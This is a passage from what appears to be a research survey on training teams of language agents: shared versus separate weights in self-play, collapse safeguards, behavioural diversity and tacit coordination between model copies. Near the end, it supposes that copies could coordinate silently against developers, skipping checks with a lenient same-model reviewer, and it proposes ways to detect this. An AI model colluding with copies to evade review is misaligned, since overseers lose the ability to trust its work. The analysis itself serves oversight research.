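Both roles start from the same base model but have separate weights. In each round, the Generator first trains against a frozen Solver. The Generator is then frozen and writes a large pool of tasks. The system removes duplicates and tasks with inconsistent answers, and the Solver trains on the rest, from easy to hard. Acikgoz and colleagues report a relative improvement of 92.5% over the base model, and they call separate parameters "essential". They say that sharing parameters causes learning conflicts, particularly when both roles have many possible outputs and different rewards.

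Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, claims the reverse for formally verified programs. In his system, one 3-billion-parameter model writes specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, and then writes programs to meet them. A compiler checks each program. The proposer earns a reward only when exactly one of the solver's eight attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of this is:

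8 × p × (1 − p)⁷

It is highest, at 39%, when p = 1/8. At p = 1/2, close to the success rate that Tool-R0 rewards most, it is only 3%. ANCORA thus favours much harder tasks than Tool-R0 does.

After a warm-up stage, self-play raised the model's success rate on the Dafny2Verus benchmark from 26.6% to 81.5%. Training started from the benchmark's own specifications, so this result doesn't measure performance on unseen problems. When Yang started from Dafny2Verus and tested on two other benchmarks, success rose from 8.8% to 36.2% on one and from 6.2% to 17.2% on the other.

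These results show that a shared policy can learn both roles, but not that it learns them better than two models would. Comparing it with PSV, the only other trained self-play system in Yang's comparison, doesn't settle this, because the two systems differ in how the proposer and solver learn. Yang also ran versions that ignored one role's loss. Without the proposer's loss, progress stalled by step 300, and at step 499 the score was 14.4 points below the full system's. Without the solver's loss, performance had fallen below its starting point by step 400. Training each role therefore matters, but neither version tests separate models, because the remaining loss still updated the weights that both roles used. All of these results come from single runs.

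Several differences between the systems could explain why sharing worked in one and hurt in the other. Yang notes that writing a specification is closely linked to writing a program that meets it, and suggests that shared weights keep the two roles from drifting apart. In Tool-R0, the Generator invents requests and tool lists in many domains while the Solver only chooses calls, so the roles may overlap less. Zhao and colleagues gave the same explanation for cooperative roles, and it has the same weakness here, because nobody measured the overlap beforehand.

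The training schedule may matter too. ANCORA updates both roles in the same step and corrects for the solver's much longer outputs, which would otherwise dominate the update. Tool-R0 trains one role for a whole phase before switching to the other. A shared model on that schedule could get worse at creating tasks during each Solver phase. Training ANCORA with two sets of weights and Tool-R0 with one, leaving everything else unchanged, would settle the question.

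### Which safeguards prevent collapse

Self-play can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the roles share weights. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used one model with two prompts throughout and varied the tasks it learned from. The proposer writes a Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. A gate admits a task to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice.

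They compared two rewards for the solver. One checks its answer against the program's real output. The other measures agreement among 16 answers to the same task. If 12 answers agree on a wrong output and the other 4 are correct, the wrong ones earn 12/16 = 0.75 and the correct ones 4/16 = 0.25, so training reinforces the mistake. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's accuracy falls, and it measures accuracy against either the real output or the proposer's own claim about the output. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always give one clear answer. The results are percentages of correct predictions, with Python first and the tiny language second:

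| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correctness | 71 / 61 | 0.2 / 50 |
| Real output | Agreement | 67 / 63 | 0.2 / 38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | 67 / 60 | 0.7 / 18 |
| Own claim | Correctness | Not tested | 0.6 / 58 |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language. Every version improved with the gate, even when the solver's reward was computed without the right answer. Without the gate, every Python version collapsed. Rewarding correctness did not prevent this because the pool filled with programs whose output could change from run to run. In the tiny language, which rules out such programs, the solver collapsed only when it was rewarded for agreement.

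With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the model collapsed faster when the proposer's reward was made more accurate by using real outputs. Pu and colleagues think the proposer then wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers converged more quickly, whether or not they were right.

Small leaks were hard to notice from test scores alone. When the gate admitted 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems held up until the leak was much larger.

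These experiments show that a shared policy can be stable or collapse depending on its data. Two separate models might fail in the same way, because answers can converge on a mistake regardless of the proposer's weights. A developer who doesn't check the data first could therefore mistake bad tasks for a conflict between roles.

Yang's results suggest that checking tasks is not always enough. Training without the warm-up collapsed even though the compiler checked every program. Before the warm-up, his model solved only 0.4% of the benchmark's problems. If every problem had that success rate, all eight attempts would fail about 97% of the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal. At the 26.6% success rate after the warm-up, all eight would fail about 8% of the time. Pu and colleagues' model began with a success rate of about 14% in Python, which may be why a gate was enough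 there.

A proposer can also keep writing valid tasks while its output becomes less random. In Yang's main run, the proposer's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are, fell from 1.443 at the start to 0.486 after about 2,000 steps and 0.232 about 250 steps later. Progress levelled off late in the run, and Yang thinks reduced exploration may have contributed. The solver also became predictable. Of 74 problems in one benchmark, it solved 30 in all 100 attempts, 40 in none, and the other four in only some.

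## Whether the agents behave differently from one another

"Diversity" has at least three meanings in a team of agents, and arguments about shared weights often confuse them. Late in ANCORA's training, the model still did two different jobs, as proposer and solver, but repeated attempts at the same problem nearly always had the same outcome.

Role diversity is the difference between jobs. For the same problem, the coder writes a program and the tester writes a test. Sample diversity is the difference between repeated outputs of one role on one prompt, and GRPO has no learning signal without it. Method diversity is the range of approaches the whole team can produce, such as finding a path by searching forward from the start or backward from the goal.

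A team can vary in one of these ways without varying in the others. A coder and a tester can do very different jobs while the coder writes the same program every time. A coder's programs can also differ in wording and layout but all use the same algorithm. If three solvers each always use their own method, they have no sample diversity, but together they cover three methods. This coverage matters when only an unusual method solves the problem. If each of three identical solvers tries that method 5% of the time, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Including one specialist that always uses the method raises the chance to 100%.

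### Measuring and setting role diversity

*System Neural Diversity* (2023) introduced a measure of role diversity for simulated robots and similar agents. It first compares the agents in pairs, then combines the results into one number, SND. For n agents and a set O of observations:

SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)|O|) × Σ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

The sum runs over every pair of agents and every observation o. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one agent's distribution of actions into the other's.

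In a simplified case with one observation and two actions, three agents choose action A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the distance between two agents is the difference between their probabilities, the three pairs have distances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and SND is the mean, 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53. If all three agents chose A with probability 0.5, SND would be 0, even though any two of them would pick different actions half the time. SND therefore measures role diversity but not sample diversity.

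Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called DiCo that fixes SND at a chosen value. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own, as in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but DiCo rescales the individual parts instead of penalising them:

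πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (SND_target / SND_current) × πᵢ_individual(o)

SND_current is the diversity of the individual parts before rescaling. Suppose the shared part pushes each of two robots to the right with a force of 1, and their individual parts add +0.5 and −0.5, which are 1 apart. For a target diversity of 4, DiCo multiplies the individual parts by 4, so the robots' forces become 3 and −1, which are 4 apart. A target of 0 removes the individual parts and leaves one shared policy.

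The target fixes only the average difference between the agents, and they learn where to differ. In one task, two robots with the same view had to reach different goals. With a target of 0, both stopped midway between the goals. With higher targets, they learned to differ most in the area between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions.

Sharing parameters forces SND to 0 only if the agents receive no role label, though Bettini and colleagues state the claim without this condition. Given the labels "1", "2" and "3", a single policy could choose action A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives the same SND of 0.53 as three separate policies. The calculation has to treat the label as part of the agent, so that each agent keeps its own label when all of them are given the same observation. Bettini and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a shared policy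 can imitate diverse behaviour by responding to its input, though they cite evidence that sharing can make such behaviour harder to learn. Among language agents, Zhao and colleagues' shared policy for Plan-Path learned two different roles, with the role prompts as labels.

Separate weights don't guarantee diversity either. In a game of tag, two chasers with unconstrained individual parts reached an SND of only 0.3. Both ran straight at their target, much like chasers with a fully shared policy, and earned only slightly more reward. When DiCo set SND to 0.6, the reward almost doubled, and the chasers learned to spread out and cut off the target's escape. In another task, training was more effective when SND was held below the level the agents reached by themselves. A developer therefore has to find a suitable SND by experiment or from knowledge of the task.

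DiCo requires continuous actions, such as forces, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model's choice of tokens. In *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in teams of language models. They add a training component that encourages the models to behave differently, because their roles might otherwise converge.

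### When different actions make sharing costly

If roles need different behaviour, a measure of that difference might predict when sharing a model will hurt performance. Before researchers trained teams of language agents this way, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on small networks in simple games in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*. They recorded how often each agent took each action over a period of play, measured the distance between these frequencies for every pair of agents, and averaged the distances.

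In their theoretical analysis, when n agents share a network, each learns from n times as much experience, so the error from limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With four agents, it is about half as large. But sharing adds a second error, which grows with the distance between each agent's ideal value estimates and the shared ones. More data does not reduce this error, but it disappears if the ideal estimates are all the same.

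The table shows results from StarCraft battles. The last three columns give the reward gained between the point where the arrangements began to differ and the end of training. Hu and colleagues calculated action diversity in two ways, and the table uses the version with larger values.

| Team | Diversity of actions | Separate networks | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical units, three enemies | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
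| Two identical units | 12.2 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Four identical units, four enemies | 19.3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| Three different units | 22.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Four different units | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Full sharing matched or beat separate networks in the two battles with the least diversity and lost in the other three. Its disadvantage did not always grow with diversity, since it lost by more at a diversity of 19.3 than at 22.0. The third battle also shows that identical units can need different behaviour, and partial sharing worked best there.

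Hu and colleagues recommend separate networks when the agents' actions differ a lot. However, they measured the differences in agents that already had separate networks, so a developer would have to train that version of the team before using the rule. A coder and a tester would probably score as very different on any such measure because programs don't look like tests, even if the two agents use the same underlying skills.

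### Separate copies over several rounds of training

Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can make them less varied, because each round makes the answers it already tends to give more likely. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Multiagent Finetuning* by training several copies of one model on different data. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected examples, rather than reinforcement learning.

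Three generators each answer a question. Three critics then read a summary of the other agents' answers and write revised ones, and the majority answer becomes the final one. The method also uses the majority answer to select training data, so it needs no answer key. Each generator trains on its own first answers that matched the majority. Each critic trains on its own records that ended in the majority answer, including some where the first answer differed from it and a later one matched.

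Subramaniam and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why identical copies should drift apart. Each copy has a fixed total of skill divided among three topics, and it practises most on the topics where it already succeeds. Suppose chance gives one copy skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. In each round, every skill is multiplied by one plus itself, which here gives 0.56, 0.39 and 0.39, and the results are divided by their total so that they sum to 1 again. The strongest skill is 0.42 after one round and 0.44 after two, by which time the other two have fallen to 0.28 each. Another copy may start with a lead in a different topic, so small random differences between copies can grow. However, real copies need not have a fixed total of skill.

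In their main experiment, Subramaniam and colleagues trained teams of agents on 500 problems from the easier levels of MATH and tested them on another 500. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for the team built on Microsoft's Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for the team built on Mistral. When they repeatedly trained a single model instead, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell.

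They measured diversity in four ways:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | How improbable one agent's answer is according to another agent |
| Embedding dissimilarity | How far apart the answers are when another model converts them into lists of numbers that represent their content |
| Consensus | The share of agents whose final answer differs from the majority's |
| KL divergence | How much the token probabilities of different agents' answers differ, as estimated by another model |

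On all four measures, the separately trained agents kept or increased their diversity over the rounds and stayed more diverse than the single model. But none of them counts solution methods. The consensus measure is especially hard to interpret, because when a mathematics problem has one right answer, disagreement means that at least one agent is wrong. Diversity and accuracy rose together over the rounds, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

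The comparison also changes more than whether the agents share weights, because the full system has six models and trains some of them specifically as critics. Results after one round suggest that the critics were important. The table gives accuracy on MATH, with standard errors of about two points:

| Base model | One trained model in a debate | Separate generators, no critics | Separate generators and critics |
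|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

For all four base models, separate generators without critics did no better than a single trained model. They may do better after several rounds, when the single model has lost more of its variety, but the benefit in the first round seems to depend on trained critics.

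Subramaniam and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to make the agents differ. Raising the single model's sampling temperature, which makes its outputs more random, did not work as well as separate training. Giving each agent an identity label in its prompt, such as "GEN1" or "CRIT1", scored 50.8% with Llama 3, compared with 57.4% for separate training. They don't make clear whether they had fine-tuned the model that received the labels, and an untrained Llama 3 debate without labels scored a similar 51.6%, so this result is weak evidence against training one model with labels.

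### More copies or different models

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding identical agents with adding different ones. It used three models from different families, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, without training them as a team. Teams of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks and either voted or debated. In some teams, each agent also had a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

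Adding more identical agents helped little after about four. Sixteen of them reached 65.3% by voting, while two agents that differed in both model and persona reached 67.7%. Yang and colleagues explain this in terms of effective channels, which are sources of information that do not repeat one another. In their idealised theory, if each channel has a chance α of supplying a missing piece of information, the share still missing after K channels is at most (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.3, at most 49% is still missing after two channels and 24% after four. Adding a sixteenth identical agent may barely increase K.

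They estimate K from the answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their content. The estimate, K*, is 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and equals the number of agents if the answers have nothing in common. Two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, count as about 1.22 channels.

The next table shows voting results. The first column of figures gives the best accuracy at any team size across the benchmarks, and the other two cover ARC, a set of science questions.

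| Team | Best accuracy | Accuracy on ARC | K* on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.201 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.349 |
| Different models, one prompt | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.245 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.521 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the number of effective channels governs performance, but the two middle rows don't fit that conclusion well. Personas raised K* about three times as much as different models did, but added only 0.2 points of accuracy on ARC, compared with 2.5 for different models. Personas may mainly change how an agent explains its answer, which affects the embedding but gives the vote no new information. Different models also make different mistakes, so a vote can correct more of them. Personas did add accuracy when the team already contained different models.

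These figures may overstate the advantage of using different models. The single-model results are averages over three teams, one for each base model, so a mixed team may beat that average partly because it includes the strongest model. Sixteen copies of the strongest model would be a stronger baseline. All three models are small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger ones.

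### How much models from different developers have in common

Using models from different lineages adds less diversity if developers train them on similar data and towards similar goals. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions that real users might ask and collected 50 answers to each question from every model. One model's answers to the same question were usually alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if their training overlaps.

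These similarities are hard to judge without knowing how alike two answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better comparison in the same models' answers. They paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range for answers from different models. Two models can therefore score in that range because they answered the same question in a similar style, even if their ideas differed.

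Part of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported for answers to the same prompt. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it measures sample diversity more than agreement between developers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also classified the ideas directly. When asked for a metaphor about time, 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models mentioned a river in 90.2% of their answers, and 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did so in 80.5%. A team of models from several companies would therefore still tend to produce the same first idea for this prompt. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and nobody has measured how often people would also choose a river.

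Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt had an effect similar to that of Yang and colleagues' personas. When they told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of variety similar to K* rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the answers together. The effective number of distinct ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. However, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

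### What prompts, separate training and lineage add

A role prompt is usually enough to make agents take on different roles, but prompts less reliably make them use different methods. Personas and requests for originality change the agents' wording a great deal, but their answers or ideas much less.

Training agents separately lets them develop different behavior and may stop them from settling on the same few answers over many rounds. Subramaniam and colleagues' results support this for copies of one base model, although some of the benefit came from their trained critics. Agents that are free to differ may still learn the same strategy, as in DiCo's game of tag. A developer who wants variety should therefore measure it during training rather than assume that separate weights will produce it.

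Of the ways to make agents differ, using unrelated models has the strongest evidence of improving a team's accuracy on questions with definite answers, where it helped much more than personas alone. It seems to help less on open-ended prompts, where the most common idea is often the same across models from different companies. Yang and colleagues didn't train their mixed teams, and Subramaniam and colleagues trained only copies of one base model, so neither study shows whether unrelated models would stay more diverse than copies after training as a team.

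## Whether shared weights make coordination without communication easier

Models that tend to give the same answer add little to a vote, but that tendency can help agents make matching choices without exchanging messages. Tacit coordination means making matching or complementary choices without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often manage it through focal points, options that stand out to everyone for reasons other than their payoffs. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100.

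Language agents can coordinate without communicating for three reasons. They may have the same dispositions, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same prompt. They may have learned a convention by training together, as drivers in one country learn which side of the road to use. Or an agent may know that its partner is a copy and reason that the partner will reach the same conclusion. Sharing weights guarantees only the same dispositions. Models with separate weights can also form conventions, and an agent can reason about its partner as a copy only if it knows that the partner is one.

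### When copies match and when they collide

Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two copies that draw independently make the same choice with probability:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

If the partner is a different model with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, they match with probability:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29

Some tasks require two agents to make different choices, such as each editing a different file. On these tasks, the copies succeed only 46% of the time, compared with 71% for the mixed pair.

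| Pair | Same choice | Different choices |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 54% | 46% |
| One copy and a partner with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 | 29% | 71% |
| One copy and a partner that always takes the first option | 70% | 30% |
| Two copies that always take the first option | 100% | 0% |
| Two copies that choose evenly | 33% | 67% |

A copy isn't always the best partner for matching. The original model matches a partner that always takes the first option 70% of the time, because that partner is more predictable. For two models with probabilities p and q, the general relation is:

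average match rate of the two same-model pairs − match rate of the mixed pair = ½ × Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so a mixed pair never matches more often than the average of the two same-model pairs, though it can match more often than one of them.

A role label can help copies make different choices, as in the two-action game, but only if the policy links each label to a different choice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test in which identical agents must divide up a set of targets, choosing simultaneously and without messages. With random sampling turned off, the agents never completed an episode, even when the prompt gave each one a fixed role as leader or follower. Presumably the labels distinguished the agents but didn't determine which target each should take. Random sampling led the agents to make different choices at some steps, but it made them worse at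 a version of the task that required them to choose the same target.

### What language models find salient

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question has a few options. Under one instruction the player picks any option, under another the player guesses a partner's choice, and under a third the player tries to coordinate with the partner. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

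The score is based on the probability that two randomly chosen answers agree. If mⱼ of n answers name option j, that probability is:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 give (42 + 2 + 0) / 90, or about 0.49. Multiplying this by the number of options makes scores comparable between questions with different numbers of options. Choosing uniformly at random then scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

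The table shows average scores when the prompt told the model to coordinate. "Culture" means the prompt also asked the model to choose as a person from that city would. The Llama column pools three models with 70 billion parameters, and the Qwen column pools two with 72 billion.

| Questions | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
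| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Restricting the pool to one family improved coordination substantially. (Their text says that people still beat the single families in Nottingham, but these averages put Llama ahead.)

The direction of the family result was almost certain in advance, because pooling models with different preferences spreads out the answers. Apart from sampling noise, a pool's match rate can't exceed the average of its members' own rates, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The result also uses different versions within a family and doesn't compare pairs of exact copies with mixed pairs.

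The models did worst where people relied on culture. Most people who were guessing or coordinating chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When a prompt recommended the most distinctive option, nearly all of the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Longer reasoning didn't help, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument before picking the first option. In a team, picking the first option would let two agents coordinate perfectly if the workflow showed them the same list in the same order, but it wouldn't help if the workflow shuffled the list.

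In another of their games, two players assign each disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, the named player earns the disc's value, and if they don't, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with those of students from an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that gives each disc to the nearer player. The human partners of GPT-oss-120B averaged 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for those of the 20-billion-parameter version.

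*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to comparing similar teams with mixed ones. It uses the stag hunt, in which players earn most if they all hunt the stag, but hunting a hare is safer for anyone who doubts the others. Without communication, four models from different families never cooperated. In a setting that included models from the same family, cooperation reached 52.2%, and one-word messages raised it to 100%. The stag hunt tests trust as well as salience, and models differ in how readily they trust. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that 25 models from seven providers had similar scores in coordination games, but in the prisoner's dilemma Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8–57%. The games were repeated, so the models could adapt to each other.

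### Conventions that strangers don't know

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to explain why agents that trained together can fail with new partners. Two players each pull a lever and score its value only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Agents from another training run may settle on a different one, so two agents from separate runs match only 1/9 of the time, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which each can identify without a prior agreement.

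Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game it relabels at random, in ways that leave the rewards unchanged:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

J is the team's expected reward, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. An agent that habitually pulls lever 3 no longer does well, because its partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine. Relabelling doesn't change the tenth lever, so the agents learn to pull it.

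Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Twelve agents from separate training runs averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another. For example, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Relabelling the colours during training raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play agent.

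*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that relabelling doesn't settle every tie. Suppose one lever pays 0.5 and two others pay 1 each. Two agents who both pull the 0.5 lever earn 0.5. Two agents who both choose from the other pair also average 0.5, because they pick the same lever half the time. One agent may therefore learn to pull the 0.5 lever while another learns to pull one of the pair, and those two never match.

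Hu and colleagues write the objective for two policies, and any two policies that train together for a joint reward can settle on an arbitrary convention, whether or not they share weights. Zhao and colleagues' role-specific policies for Plan-Path are consistent with this, since they worked well as a team only when they had trained together. Two agents from different runs can also fail when paired, even if each run used a single network for both players.

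Language models start with many habits in common, which may protect them from this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning do much worse with unfamiliar partners, while language models with no training for the game adapt to new partners with no drop in performance. Team training could replace some of these common habits with ones that only teammates share. Researchers could test this by pairing a coder from one training run with a tester from another run that differs only in its random seed.

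### Knowing that the partner is a copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that their counterparts were running the same model. The copies played one round of each game without communicating. Scores range from −1 for the worst joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 marking the payoff at the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Several open-weight models scored above 0 when the copies had to make the same choice but below −0.5 when they had to choose differently. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that reasoning alike helps copies match but leads them to the same choice even when they need different ones.

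The two commercial models don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that required different choices. Copies with nothing to tell them apart couldn't score that high. With two options and equal payoffs, they would choose differently at most half the time, and half is the equilibrium result, which scores 0. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, but their program queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those numbers, the models may have used them as role labels.

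Coordination was harder in larger groups. In teams games with four to six open-weight agents and three actions each, most scores fell below 0. Every group in the study consisted of copies that knew they were copies, so the results don't show how much that knowledge contributed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that its partner is a copy might change whether a player should cooperate. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates with a defector scores 0. Defecting against a cooperator scores more than 3, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. But if a player expects its partner to make the same choice with probability b and otherwise to defect, cooperating scores 3b on average and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/3. Critics reply that a player's choice doesn't cause its partner's, so defecting is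 still better.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before they played this game. Six moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Some models cooperated even when the score was random noise, so they were responding to the claim of similarity whether or not it was true. The paper also cites Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on expecting the partner to reason the same way, not on the partner being the same model.

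*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a game in which players can keep points or put them in a common pool. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or as the model itself. In the first two studies, the second description was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

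The table shows how naming the model as its own opponent changed its average contribution per round. The prompts told both players to put either the common good ("collective") or their own score ("selfish") first. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, and no longer asked for reasoning. Some of the differences are not statistically significant.

| Model | Collective, first study | Selfish, first study | Collective, second study | Selfish, second study |
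|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

The effects mostly shrank in the second study, and some reversed. In a third study, which used groups of four real copies, Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that it was playing itself, whereas it had contributed less in the first two studies. Telling a model that it is playing a copy can therefore change its behaviour, but developers cannot rely on the direction of the change.

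### Traits that pass through training data

Models with a common origin can also influence each other through training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference, although the data never mentioned animals. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had a common starting point.

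Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training through a rank-32 adapter, it did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. The effect weakened when the adapter's rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when training changed all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most consistently through OpenAI's training service, whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose, so adapters may not explain every case.

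The finding matters most for a team when one agent is trained on another's outputs. Role adapters on a common base come closest to the experimental conditions, although the different role prompts might weaken the effect. In ordinary team training with reinforcement learning, an agent reads its partner's messages but doesn't learn to imitate them. The experiments don't show that copies can pass hidden information to each other while they work, or that a preference acquired from another copy's outputs would help them coordinate.

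### Fewer messages and less to observe

Tacit coordination is most useful when messages are unreliable or hard to send, as they can be for robots exploring separate areas. Most language teams can exchange text, and in one version of the stag hunt a single word was enough for full cooperation. Shared weights might still shorten the messages. If a planner leaves a detail out of its instructions, a worker running on the same model may fill it in as the planner would have. This is an inference from the matching calculation. It could be tested by comparing how many tokens same-model and mixed teams need to reach the same score.

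Agents could coordinate on something their developers don't want without leaving any message in the logs. If two copies are both inclined to skip a tedious check, neither has to propose skipping it, and a reviewer with the same inclination may be lenient about the omission. The Hanabi experiments show that ordinary training for a joint reward can produce conventions that outsiders misread. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperate more when they believe their partner is similar to them. None of these experiments tested whether language agents would combine these abilities to work against their developers, so that remains an inference.

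Observers can also look for such agreement in what the agents do. Hu and colleagues tabulated how each Hanabi agent responded to each of its partner's actions, which revealed many of the conventions. Shared weights make some of this agreement easier to detect, because a developer can ask the model the same question many times and estimate how often two copies would agree. Conventions from joint training may not show up in answers to isolated questions, but replacing one agent with its counterpart from another training run can expose them, because the team's score should fall.

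## Whether one agent can independently check another

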